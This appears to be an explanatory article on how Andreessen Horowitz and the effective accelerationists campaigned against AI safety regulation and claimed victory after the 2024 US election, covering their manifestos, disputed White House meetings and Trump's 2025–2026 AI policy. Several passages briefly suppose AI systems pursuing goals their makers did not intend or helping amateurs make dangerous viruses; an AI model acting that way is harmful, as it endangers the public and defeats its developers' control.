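# How Andreessen Horowitz and the accelerationists claimed political victory over AI safety

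## Who the accelerationists are and what they wanted

After Donald Trump won the November 2024 US presidential election, a group of technology investors and online activists announced that they had beaten the people who wanted governments to slow or regulate AI for the sake of safety. Many of them call themselves accelerationists, meaning that they want companies to develop AI as fast as possible and oppose rules that would get in the way. The most powerful organisation among them is Andreessen Horowitz, a California venture capital firm also known as a16z. In the two years before the election, its founders and their allies wrote down what they believed and what they wanted from government, so their claim of victory can be checked against their original demands.

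Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the early web browser company Netscape, and Ben Horowitz, who worked with him there, started the venture capital firm a16z in 2009. Venture capital firms raise money from large investors, buy stakes in young companies and earn their return when some of those companies become very valuable. AI is now central to a16z's business. In January 2026 the firm announced more than $15 billion of new money, its largest fundraising ever, including $1.7 billion for AI infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion across five funds for tech startup investments* (2026). All US venture firms together raised $66.1 billion for new funds in 2025, according to preliminary figures in Axios' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new funds* (2026). In August a16z added $1.1 billion for chips, data centres and robotics, according to Stanciuc's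 *a16z has raised $1.1bn to invest in the physical layer of AI* (2026). Days later, George and Raghuram's *Expanding the a16z Growth Fund and Platform* (2026) put the firm's latest fund for more mature startups at $8.5 billion. Some of the firm's AI investments have already produced large returns. SpaceX bought the coding tool Cursor, and Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The two deals are worth over $8 billion to a16z, according to The Information's *How Andreessen Horowitz Turned Its AI Bets Into an $8 Billion Bonanza*.

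The accelerationists' opponents are the AI safety movement, made up of researchers, organisations and funders who believe advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, and who want precautions, often by law. They worry that developers do not know how to make a very capable system reliably behave as intended, and that such a system could help someone build a biological weapon. Some of their early money came from effective altruists, who try to work out from evidence where a donation does the most good. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden addressed these worries in an executive order on AI (a written instruction to federal agencies, which a later president can revoke). The order did not ban any model or require a licence, but any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold above any model known at the time, had to tell the government and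 share its safety test results. The order also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement laboratory, to write testing guidelines. The Commerce Department was to draft rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models, and to study the risks of models that anyone can download. Other parts of the order dealt with civil rights and workers.

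### The moral case for speed

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) is the fullest statement of what the camp believes. Andreessen posted it on 16 October 2023, two weeks before Biden signed the order. It reads like a creed, with many lines beginning "We believe", but it also makes a step-by-step argument.

Andreessen holds that everything good is "downstream of growth", and that a society that stops growing turns to infighting, decays and eventually dies. He counts three sources of growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He says that populations in developed countries are shrinking and that the use of natural resources runs into physical and political limits, so only technology can keep growth going forever. He gives two reasons why free markets are the best way to produce that technology. The first, which he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek,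 is that no planner can collect the knowledge that buyers and sellers hold. The second is that the public gets most of the benefit, for which he cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value.

Andreessen calls AI a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from many causes, including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He therefore argues that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls the deaths that result from preventing such an AI "a form of murder".

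Near the end of the manifesto, Andreessen lists its enemies, which he says are bad ideas and not bad people. He describes a sixty-year "mass demoralization campaign" against technology that has gone by twelve names. The first is "existential risk", the AI safety movement's own term for threats to human survival, and later ones include "sustainability", "trust and safety" and "risk management". He calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". Meyer (2023) rejected that claim in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, and a text that names statism, central planning and regulatory capture as enemies is hard to read as anything but political. The firm still promotes the manifesto. Horowitz and Andreessen (2026) reissued their podcast episode about it, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and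 Ben Horowitz*, on 1 January 2026.

Most people in the AI safety movement would agree that AI can save lives, but they disagree with the accelerationists about what follows from that. Suppose a precaution delays AI by d years and lowers the chance of a catastrophe by p. If AI would save L lives a year and the catastrophe would kill N people, the delay loses d × L lives and the precaution saves, on average, p × N. The precaution is worthwhile whenever p × N is larger than d × L.

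Suppose a precaution delays AI by one year and lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive. If AI would save a million lives a year, the delay saves as many lives on average as it loses once it lowers that risk by 1 in 8,000. Even if AI would prevent every death on Earth, roughly 60 million a year, a reduction of 0.75 percentage points would be enough. These numbers are illustrative rather than measured, but they show that to conclude no precaution is justified, Andreessen must also assume that the risk is close to zero or that precautions would do nothing to reduce it.

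He had argued for a near-zero risk four months earlier. Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error": AI is mathematics and code, it has no goals, and it will no more come alive than a toaster will. This does not carry much weight. A chess program is not alive either, and it still beats people who are trying to win. What matters is whether a system ends up pursuing some target its makers did not intend, and the fact that it consists of code does not settle that. The critic Alan Jacobs, in marginal notes on Andreessen's essay, also caught him promising AI tutors that are "infinitely compassionate" a few pages before he insists that AI cannot want anything. (Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, so he is not making the safety movement's case for it.)

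Andreessen's point about evidence is much better. He asks what would falsify the prediction of catastrophe, and how anyone would know the danger was getting close. Without an answer, the probability of catastrophe is a guess, and a guess multiplied by 8 billion people will justify almost any restriction, even one that lasts for decades. His example is nuclear power. He blames the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that a new technology should wait until someone shows it is safe, for keeping the United States from building the reactors it needed.

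The safety side's best reply is that L is also a guess, and that a risk isn't zero just because nobody can measure it. Extinction, unlike a mistaken delay, can't be reversed. Many precautions also take little time, since a company can test a finished model for dangerous abilities without stopping all work on AI. Andreessen is right that anyone who wants to slow AI should count the people who die waiting. Those deaths are a reason to keep delays short, but not nearly enough reason to have no precautions.

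### Effective accelerationism

Andreessen ended the manifesto with a list of "patron saints" that included Adam Smith, Friedrich Nietzsche and two pseudonymous Twitter accounts, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord. Both accounts belong to founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts that "Beff Jezos" introduced e/acc in a tweet in May 2022, and that several users replied by asking what it was. The name is a dig at effective altruism, which the founders disliked before they had a doctrine of their own. In a March 2023 audio discussion, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Beff recalls that the founders "started ripping on EAs and AI safety" and bonded over it.

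*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a set of quick notes by beff from July 2022, starts from physics and draws on the work of the physicist Jeremy England. England proposed that matter with a steady supply of outside energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that are good at absorbing that energy and giving it off as heat. On this view, life is one such form. The e/acc founders argue that intelligence, markets and AI continue the same process, because each captures and uses more energy than what came before. Their goal is therefore to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they command, and they see building AI quickly as the way to do it.

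A commenter in *what are some good critiques of e/acc*, a thread on the effective altruists' forum, calls this the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of concluding that something is good because nature does it. The commenter says believers answer that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. But an acceleration that nobody can stop would not need a movement to defend it, and if regulators can stop it, physics has not settled whether they should.

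Andreessen's case doesn't depend on any of this. He argues from human welfare (cheaper goods, higher wages, longer lives) and insists that what he calls the "techno-capital machine" works for people. The e/acc founders value the spread of intelligence and consciousness, whether in humans or machines. Both trust markets, and a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *based beff jezos and the accelerationists* thought the real divide with the other side was over whether markets by themselves push AI towards good behaviour. The philosophical difference between Andreessen and the e/acc founders has mattered little for policy, since both arguments lead to opposing rules on building AI.

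On 1 December 2023 Forbes identified Beff as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist and former Google engineer, in *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?* (Baker-White, 2023). A university forensics laboratory matched Beff's voice to Verdon's. Verdon had co-founded Extropic, a startup that designs chips for AI, so he too had a commercial interest in faster AI development. By then Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the startup programme Y Combinator, had both added "e/acc" to their social media profiles, and Baker-White counted several dozen other prominent people in Silicon Valley who had begun to align themselves with the movement.

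### Baptists and bootleggers

In the June 2023 essay, Andreessen also offered a theory of why people want AI regulation. He took it from economists who write about Prohibition, the US ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining society. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked the ban because it removed their lawful competitors. Andreessen writes that the Baptists in AI truly fear catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if rules shut out startups and open-source AI (models that anyone may download, run and change). This outcome, in which regulation comes to serve the companies it regulates, is called regulatory capture.

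He says the bootleggers always win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the bank reform Congress passed in 2010, after which the "too big to fail" banks grew even larger. He also says that researchers paid to warn about AI are probably bootleggers, and he calls the AI risk community a cult.

There was something to the worry about capture. In 2023 heads of large AI companies told the Senate they wanted regulation, and a handful of companies negotiated voluntary safety commitments with the White House without any smaller developers present. A licence to build AI would cost a giant company very little but might put a five-person company out of business. But the theory concerns who profits from a rule, and Andreessen himself allows that the Baptists may be right about the danger and still end up as cover for someone else. If they are right, capture is a reason to write the rule carefully. Jacobs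 pointed out in his notes that the theory also applies to people who profit from having no rule, including Andreessen, who makes more money the more AI succeeds.

In the essay, Andreessen argued that large AI companies and startups should both build "as fast and aggressively as they can", with no government protection for the large ones. He wanted no regulatory barriers to open-source AI. He also wanted governments to work with companies to use AI for defence against criminals and terrorists. He named Chinese dominance in AI as the greatest risk and said the West should beat China.

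### Little Tech and the rule about use

A year later the firm turned this into a political programme. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), published on 5 July 2024, called technology startups "Little Tech" and declared bad government policy "the #1 threat" to them. It argued that startups lack the money and brands of established companies, which can also "wire the government" against them. Andreessen and Horowitz promised to support politicians who backed startups and oppose those who did not, whatever their party or other views. Both men endorsed Trump later that month.

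The agenda contains little about AI, though it became a symbol of the fight over it. Andreessen and Horowitz complain that regulators were getting permission to treat AI as they had treated blockchain companies, with "brute force investigations" and threats. They want factories and weapons built around AI. They do not discuss catastrophic risk or mention Biden's order by name. Much of the rest is about venture capital. They object to a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, and to regulators blocking big companies' acquisitions of startups, which are one of the main ways a fund like theirs makes money.

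The firm's rule for AI is "regulate use, do not regulate development". Matt Perault, its head of AI policy, and Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, explain the rule in a16z's podcast *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*. Regulating use means punishing people who use AI to break consumer protection, civil rights or criminal law. The rule excludes licences to build models, reporting duties triggered by the amount of computing power, and mandatory audits and impact assessments. Biden's order contained such a reporting duty. McCune says the firm denounced parts of the order, and that the order inspired many of the bad bills he later saw in the states. He and Perault both complain that people hear only the second half of the slogan and conclude that a16z wants no regulation.

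A startup might sell software for screening job applications that rejects older applicants more often than equally qualified younger ones. Under a16z's rule, an employer who uses the software breaks anti-discrimination law, and the state can sue. If the startup advertised the software as free of bias, it may also have broken consumer protection law. But the startup does not have to test the software before selling it, or keep records that would show the pattern.

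Colorado passed a law that requires roughly those things. Perault objects that a company with no lawyer on staff must decide whether its product counts as "high risk" and then write assessments that may not remove the bias. He preferred an alternative bill that would only have confirmed that using AI to discriminate is illegal. His complaint about paperwork is reasonable, but the alternative would leave discrimination hard to detect. The bias shows up only across thousands of applications, in data that the employer and the vendor hold, so a rejected applicant can't see it. Unless someone has a duty to examine that data, the state may never learn that it has a case.

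The gap in the law widens as the harm grows. If the screening software were instead a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, it might guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. The amateur could be prosecuted if he survived and was caught, but the developer who released the model without testing it may have broken no law.

When the podcast's host raised bioterrorism, Perault said it was "conceivable" that rules on use would one day fall short, and that policy should start with existing law but probably not end there. He also defended waiting for harm to occur, saying that the legal system works that way and that a16z's listeners would not want the state to predict which of them might commit a crime and act in advance. That comparison fits people better than products, since governments require crash tests before a carmaker sells a car and clinical trials before a company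 sells a drug. The AI safety movement is mostly asking for an equivalent of crash tests for AI.

Perault would give the federal government a role in regulating how companies develop AI and limit states to policing harmful conduct within their borders. The firm later used this division to argue for federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state AI laws.

### Whose interests

Critics say that the firm speaks for its portfolio, and that its talk of Little Tech hides how much it has in common with the largest technology companies. Andreessen joined the board of Facebook, now Meta, in 2008, and still held that seat when he was writing about the dangers of incumbents. On 1 November 2024, four days before the election, a16z and Microsoft published a joint statement. *AI for Startups* (Horowitz, Smith and colleagues, 2024), whose signatories included Andreessen and Microsoft's chief executive,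 Satya Nadella, said that "Little Tech and Big Tech can work successfully together". The two companies asked for regulation aimed at the "application and misuse" of AI, only where its benefits exceed its costs, and for copyright law that leaves AI companies free to train on data. Microsoft, one of the world's largest incumbents, and a16z, the self-appointed champion of startups, thus held the same position on the central question of whether to regulate how companies build AI.

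The firm does not deny its financial interest. McCune admits that when he tells lawmakers that a16z's interests match the country's, "it sounds like I'm pitching my book", trader's slang for promoting what you already own. He also says that half the offices he visits want him out. He argues that the startups a16z funds will create the jobs and defence technology the country needs. Perault adds that a16z's funds run for ten years, so the firm loses money if people come to see AI as a scam or a danger to their communities. On Big Tech, McCune and Perault reply that startups and giants agree on some things and disagree on others, especially rules that only a company with a thousand-person compliance team can follow.

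The ten-year horizon is a good answer to the charge that a16z wants a quick profit from shoddy products, but a much weaker answer to concerns about the risks the safety movement cares about most. An investor can lose only the money it put in, while a catastrophe would harm everyone, so a fund that weighs only its own returns will accept a higher risk of catastrophe than the public would.

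## The 2024 election and the disputed White House meetings

On 16 July 2024, eleven days after they published the Little Tech Agenda, Andreessen and Horowitz went on their firm's podcast to explain why they were backing Trump. For Andreessen this was a change of party. He had supported the Democrat in five presidential elections between 1996 and 2016, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. Public records show that he gave at least $4.5 million to pro-Trump super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. (Andreessen and his wife were small early investors in The Free Press, as the outlet discloses.)

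AI was one of several reasons. Fortune (2024) reported that Andreessen argued an anti-capitalist wing of the Democratic Party threatened to tax startups and their investors out of existence. The two men also accused Gary Gensler, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, of running a campaign against cryptocurrency, in which a16z is one of the largest investors. They were also annoyed that they could not get meetings. They had asked Gensler for one at least half a dozen times, once through a man who had shared an office with him at MIT, and they had tried and failed to meet Biden.

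Mike Masnick, who quotes long passages of the podcast in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), thinks the complaint was about access and never about policy. That goes too far. Gensler's agency was suing crypto companies, so a crypto investor who could not get a meeting with him had a policy problem too. On AI, the two men did have access, but they disliked what they heard. Horowitz said they had met Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary.

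Trump, by contrast, hosted them for a three-hour dinner at his golf club in Bedminster, New Jersey, about ten days before the podcast. On air, they read out the Republican platform's promise to repeal Biden's "dangerous executive order" on AI, and Andreessen said they had "confirmed all this" with Trump. Masnick writes that Trump rewrote part of the platform after the dinner, but the passages he quotes show only that the two donors checked that Trump meant what his party had written.

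Horowitz liked the simplicity of Trump's position. As he summarised it, AI is very scary, but America has to win because a world in which China wins would be worse. He wanted the government to regulate problems once they appeared. Regulating earlier, he said, was like outlawing cars because somebody might one day build one that goes 500 miles an hour. Biden's order, which outlawed nothing, was closer to telling carmakers to report any engine far larger than those on the road and to share the crash tests.

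Horowitz hedged in October, telling his staff that he and his wife planned a significant donation to help elect Kamala Harris, Biden's vice president and by then the Democratic candidate, whom they had known for over a decade. Russell reported this in *Silicon Valley's Trump boosters celebrate* and wrote that Andreessen had never explicitly endorsed Trump, but Andreessen has since said that he did.

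### Four accounts of what officials said

Andreessen told the story of the White House meetings most dramatically after the election. On 26 November 2024 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that they were the most alarming meetings he had ever attended. Rogan asked what one does after such a meeting, and Andreessen answered, "You go endorse Donald Trump!" *Tech Billionaire Tells Joe Rogan the Govt. Plan 'to Control AI'*, a post on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, reports the exchange. In December he told the story to Bari Weiss of The Free Press. MRC Free Speech America (2026), part of a conservative media-monitoring group, quotes that interview. He gave his most detailed account to Ross Douthat of the New York Times in January 2025, and Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing* reprints the passage.

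| Account | What officials thought or said about large AI companies | What they thought or said about startups | Quoted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz, a16z podcast, July 2024 | "only a few companies will be able to field big models" | They "aren't going to be important" | Techdirt |
| Andreessen to Rogan, November 2024 | Two or three, which the government will control | "don't even start startups" | Legal Insurrection |
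| Andreessen to Weiss, December 2024 | Two or three in a "government cocoon", safe from competition and under orders | "not going to be allowed to exist" | MRC Free Speech America |
| Andreessen to Douthat, January 2025 | Two or three, which the government will directly regulate and control | "There will be no start-ups" | Mind Matters |

In July, Horowitz described the officials' position as a forecast. He complained that they thought they knew how the market would turn out, and he mocked them for never having heard of distillation, a technique in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one to get much of its ability cheaply. Bringing up distillation is a good answer to officials who predict that small companies will fall behind, but it would be a strange one if they planned to ban those companies.

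By November, Andreessen's account had changed from a forecast to a prohibition, though what he told Rogan contained both. He quoted officials as saying that there was "no way" startups could succeed and "no way" the government would permit it. An official could predict that startups would fail while still wishing them well, but saying that the government would not permit them to succeed is a threat.

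Andreessen also had reasons to hear a threat in the meetings. In 2023 he had argued in print that AI regulation would end in a government-protected cartel, as Fortune (2023) reported. He had also watched what happened to crypto. He told Rogan that banks had closed the accounts of about 30 technology founders in four years, and he blamed the government. He told Douthat that he and Horowitz took the treatment of crypto as a preview of what AI companies would face. That inference from one industry to another may have been reasonable, but it does not show what officials said in the meetings.

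The evidence that the story became more dramatic over time isn't conclusive. Andreessen and Horowitz may have been recalling different conversations or officials. They may also have been more careful in July, when those officials were still in power and might have stayed there. At least one of the more startling details probably dates from the summer. Andreessen told Douthat that he had asked how anyone could ban open-source AI, since it is only mathematics and code. Officials, he said, replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do so again. In November 2024, two months before the Douthat interview, a commenter on Legal Insurrection's post already remembered the July podcast as a warning that the administration wanted to ban basic mathematics.

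### From a meeting to a policy

Andreessen's account contains four claims, each supported by less evidence than the one before: that he met senior officials, that they predicted a market of two or three companies, that they intended to bring it about, and that this was the Biden administration's policy.

The meetings very likely took place. Horowitz named three officials within months, and Andreessen later dated the trip to May 2024 and said they had met people in the "inner core" of the White House. But Andreessen doesn't say who made any of the alarming statements, so it is unclear whether they came from Zients, Sullivan, Raimondo or someone junior to them.

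Officials also plausibly expected only a few companies to matter, because the most capable models already cost enormous sums to train. Andreessen himself said in January 2025 that only the giant cloud companies and foreign governments' investment funds would pay to scale a leading model into the billions of dollars, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Marc Andreessen*. In the same answer he counted at least six world-class developers, up from one runaway leader two years before. The officials' forecast, if they made it, therefore looked too pessimistic within a year, though plenty of people who love startups could have made it too.

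Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, disputed Andreessen's most important claim, that officials intended to let only a few firms build AI and make them follow orders. When Weiss asked him about Andreessen's account in December 2024, he replied, "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing," as Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* reported. Altman said he had been in a room with the administration and other AI companies and had never heard such a plan. He doubted that the administration was competent enough to carry one out.

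Altman's denial is decent evidence that nobody had offered OpenAI such a deal, but much weaker evidence of what an official might have told two investors in private. He was not in Andreessen's meetings, and he had a motive to deny the plan, since OpenAI would surely have been one of the two or three favoured companies. But the plan could hardly have worked without OpenAI, so he should have heard of it. He also wasn't protecting friends in the Biden administration, which had about a month left in office and which he called ineffective in the same interview (he made an exception for Raimondo, whom he called fantastic).

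Altman, who wanted safety rules for the most powerful systems, also said they should affect only OpenAI and a handful of others. This may explain part of the misunderstanding, if it was one. An official with the same view might well tell a startup investor that AI policy was about two or three companies, meaning that startups had nothing to worry about, and the investor could conclude that startups had no future.

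Another possible source of the story is the administration's wish to work more closely with the top developers. Ben Buchanan, the chief AI adviser in Biden's White House, discussed this on The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025). He said the Defense Department had paid for nuclear weapons, space technology and the early internet, which gave the government an understanding of them and some power over where they went, but that it had neither with AI. He worried that foreign spies would steal from AI companies, and said that a national security memorandum Biden signed in October 2024 was partly an offer to help protect them. Helping a company keep hackers out does not stop anyone else from starting a rival, though someone who already fears a "government cocoon" might see the offer as the beginning of one.

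The Cold War remark fits the same pattern. The United States did keep the physics of nuclear weapons secret, and even in Andreessen's telling, the officials said only that they would do the same for AI "if we need to". They claimed the power to do so but did not announce a plan to use it. As an investor in open-source software, Andreessen still had good reason to be alarmed at hearing this from a senior official.

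The administration's public actions point the other way. Biden's order had no licensing rule, and its reporting threshold was too high to affect most startups. In July 2024, two months after the meetings, Raimondo's department finished the study of freely downloadable models that Biden had asked for and recommended against restricting them for the time being. In March 2025 the journalist Ezra Klein told Buchanan that, as he understood it, the administration had done very little to hold AI back, and he brought up Andreessen's criticism. *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, a forum thread about the interview, quotes Buchanan's reply that policymakers should be humble and understand what they are doing before they act, and that nobody needed a 14-point plan for 2027 yet. His answer did not address the meetings, but it does not sound as if his colleagues had settled the industry's future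 ten months earlier.

Andreessen told Douthat that officials intended to carry out the plan in the rest of Biden's term and in a second one. Because the second term never happened, the plan would have left few traces in policy, so the public record cannot rule it out. Horowitz's conduct is harder to reconcile with Andreessen's account. If Horowitz had heard senior officials say that the administration would abolish AI startups in a second term, it makes very little sense that he planned five months later to give money to Biden's vice president, even if she was a good friend.

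The first two claims are probably true, but the claim that officials planned to forbid AI startups is unverified and rests on Andreessen's word. Notes from the meetings, or a direct account from Zients, Sullivan or Raimondo, would be better evidence than everything Altman and Buchanan have said.

### The story returns in 2026

David Sacks, an investor who became Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, later used the story against Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models and has often argued for AI regulation. In October 2025 he had accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", as Fortune (2025) reported. On 27 February 2026, after a dispute over the military's use of Anthropic's models, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Two days later Sacks reposted Andreessen's interview with Weiss, writing "True"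 and adding that the Biden AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic as soon as the administration ended. The post drew nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America.

Anthropic did hire from Biden's staff. *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a Semafor report that lists Elizabeth Kelly, Tarun Chhabra and Buchanan, along with two policy staff aligned with Republicans. But Horowitz named none of the three, and Klein introduced Buchanan in March 2025 as someone with no tie to an AI lab, so "as soon as" is wrong at least for him. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), a later attempt by the Washington Examiner to document the connection, concerns Jason Matheny, a White House official who hired staff with ties to a nonprofit that a major Anthropic investor funded. But Matheny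 left the White House in June 2022, almost two years before Andreessen's trip.

The jobs people took afterwards can suggest whom they sympathised with, but not what they said in May 2024. By March 2026 Sacks had been in the administration for over a year and would have gained a great deal from a memo that proved Andreessen right, but in that post he cited a fact about hiring instead.

### Morning in America

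Andreessen was delighted with the election result. He told Weiss that it was "morning in America", Ronald Reagan's slogan, and compared the moment to 1980, when Reagan beat Jimmy Carter. He was spending about half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home. He returned to the theme in interviews with the Hoover Institution and Fridman. He described the previous decade to Fridman as a series of "demoralization campaigns", and thought people were done with them as of November. His manifesto had used almost the same phrase, and had listed existential risk as one of the campaign's twelve names.

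Andreessen described AI safety's defeat in November as one part of a much larger change. He said that censorship, diversity programmes, the closing of bank accounts and a general feeling that success is shameful had also ended. He told Fridman that the mood had shifted among technology people who opposed Trump as well as those who supported him, and that friends in Hollywood were expecting to make comedies again.

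Other investors celebrated Trump and said little about AI. Russell collected their posts from the morning after the vote. Keith Rabois called the result a landslide, Shaun Maguire called it a "Renaissance", and Sacks called Trump a "transformational figure" whom the left could not stop. Andreessen posted "It's time to build", a motto he had used for years. Horowitz had only reposted a message about a Senate race in Ohio, in which an executive at the crypto exchange Coinbase wrote "Crypto wins....".

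The writer Nadia Asparouhova, who has followed e/acc for years, came closest to describing the election as the movement's victory. In an interview for Marketplace's *Trump's election syncs up with tech backlash against gloom and guilt* (2025), she called it a "capstone" after almost a decade of gloom in the industry, and said that technology people finally felt they had a seat at the table. But she also thought that the e/acc label had probably peaked in 2024 and given way to a broader confidence. She said its followers wanted a better government more than a smaller one. The victory she described was one of mood and access, and it didn't require anyone to win the argument about catastrophic risk.

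Voters had not been asked to settle that argument either. The New York Review of Books noted that AI appeared in the fifth bullet point of the Republican platform's third chapter, after a longer passage on cryptocurrency. Russell attributed the motives of even the industry's Republicans to crypto regulation, limits on mergers and support for Israel, and left out AI. Silicon Valley as a whole did not change sides. *Silicon Valley's shift from blue to red is a mirage* (Markoff and Siegel, 2025) argues that the region's voters remained firmly liberal in November 2024. Andreessen sees a big move to the right in San Francisco, but he concedes that 90 to 99 percent of political donations in the Valley have gone to one side, so the city could move far to the right and still be Democratic.

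Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order and took Andreessen's calls, and the election let him decide whether companies should test frontier models before releasing them. But people who voted for him because of grocery prices or immigration expressed no view on that question.

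## Victory as control of White House policy, 2025 to 2026

On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, as Andreessen and Horowitz had expected after their dinner with him. This was a real win for the accelerationists because it ended the order's main binding requirement on AI developers, a reporting duty for companies training very large models. Revoking the rest changed less, because the National Institute of Standards and Technology had already published testing guidelines and the reporting rules for cloud companies had never got past a proposal. Three days later Trump signed a replacement order, which CounselStack reprints, setting the goal to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and giving his advisers 180 days to write a plan.

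People close to the camp helped write that plan. Sacks, one of the advisers in charge, had his own investment firm and had never worked for a16z, but he wanted much the same things. Goldman (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, described him as the accelerationists' leader in Washington. Sriram Krishnan, a partner at a16z until shortly before, became the White House's senior policy adviser on AI. Scott Kupor, a16z's first employee, went on to run the office that manages the federal workforce.

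On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* quoted the line sixteen months later, when the policy had changed. Vance acknowledged that some safety concerns would remain, but he warned other governments to be suspicious when a large company asks for safety rules, which is Andreessen's argument about bootleggers. The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration. The speech changed no American rule, but it showed other governments that they could not count on Washington to help write international safety rules.

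The Biden administration had set up the AI Safety Institute to test frontier models. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety", but it was still supposed to examine whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. In May 2026 developers were still voluntarily submitting their leading models to CAISI, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026).

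The accelerationists' largest win was *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House released on 23 July 2025. In it, the administration promised to remove regulation, speed up the building of data centres and encourage open-source AI, all of which a16z had asked for. Trump signed three executive orders the same day, on "woke" AI in government, permits for data centres and exports of American AI (Arnold & Porter, *America's AI Action Plan*, 2025).

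The plan also kept several of the safety movement's proposals. It acknowledged that the most powerful models may create new national security risks, and it directed CAISI to work with developers to evaluate models for those risks. It called for research into how AI systems work inside and how to control them. It would also have required federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers, a precaution against engineered viruses. But it imposed no duties on the developers of frontier models, who could refuse the government's tests. That was close to complete success for a16z, which objected above all to mandatory rules on development.

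### The victory lap

Three weeks later, on 15 August, a16z posted *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025). *The State of American AI Policy* described a "move from 'pause AI' to 'win the AI race'" and called it one of the most dramatic shifts in tech policy in recent memory. The three partners wrote that "doomerism" had captured the debate and that Biden-era executive orders had chilled innovation. Describing the shift as a move from "pause AI" makes it sound larger than it was, because activists demanded a pause but it was never US government policy. The three partners also partly credited the shift to China's rapid progress, which had made delay look more dangerous.

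In the same month Sacks argued on X that the "doomer" predictions had turned out wrong, since the leading companies' models were staying close in ability. He tied his side's success to a claim about how AI would develop, which could prove wrong. He had also signed the introduction to the Action Plan with the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and national security adviser, Marco Rubio. The three called the plan "our roadmap to victory", according to the copy that Chiang posted. They meant victory over other countries, China above all. A government that cares most about beating China has equally good reasons to drop rules that slow its companies and to keep dangerous models out of Chinese hands.

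Reporters and critics went further than the camp did. Trump presented the plan at a Washington event co-hosted by Sacks's podcast, *All-In*. Goldman, who attended, called it a "victory lap" for the accelerationists. She wrote that Andreessen's worldview had almost entirely displaced the people who worked on AI ethics and safety under Biden. If they came back, she thought, it would be because "something goes wrong" and the public pushed back, not because of philosophical arguments. A month earlier, Metcalf (2025) had argued in *Trump 2.0 Runs on Tech Accelerationism* that accelerationism held together the whole alliance between Trump and the technology industry. But he used the word for any strategy of hastening the collapse of existing institutions, including the mass firing of civil servants and the surveillance of immigrants. That is much broader than a16z's programme for AI, so evidence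 for one isn't evidence for the other.

Even at this high point, Sacks acted as if his opponents had not yet lost. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay calling himself a technology optimist who was afraid of what AI was becoming. Sacks responded by accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture and blaming it for a frenzy of state regulation. On 3 November he took the argument to Andreessen and Horowitz's podcast. On the episode's page, a16z's *David Sacks* (2025), the firm advertised it as exposing the "regulatory capture playbook" of certain AI companies. The White House did not control state regulation. Trump could revoke one of Biden's orders with a signature, but he could not revoke a California law, even with his December order on state AI laws.

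### The summer of 2026

The administration began to back away from its 2025 policy because of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that the company released it only to selected organisations. Such a model can help attackers exploit flaws as well as help defenders repair them. By May 2026 the administration was reviving government review of powerful models before their release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described this as a Biden-era idea that Trump's own officials had once mocked.

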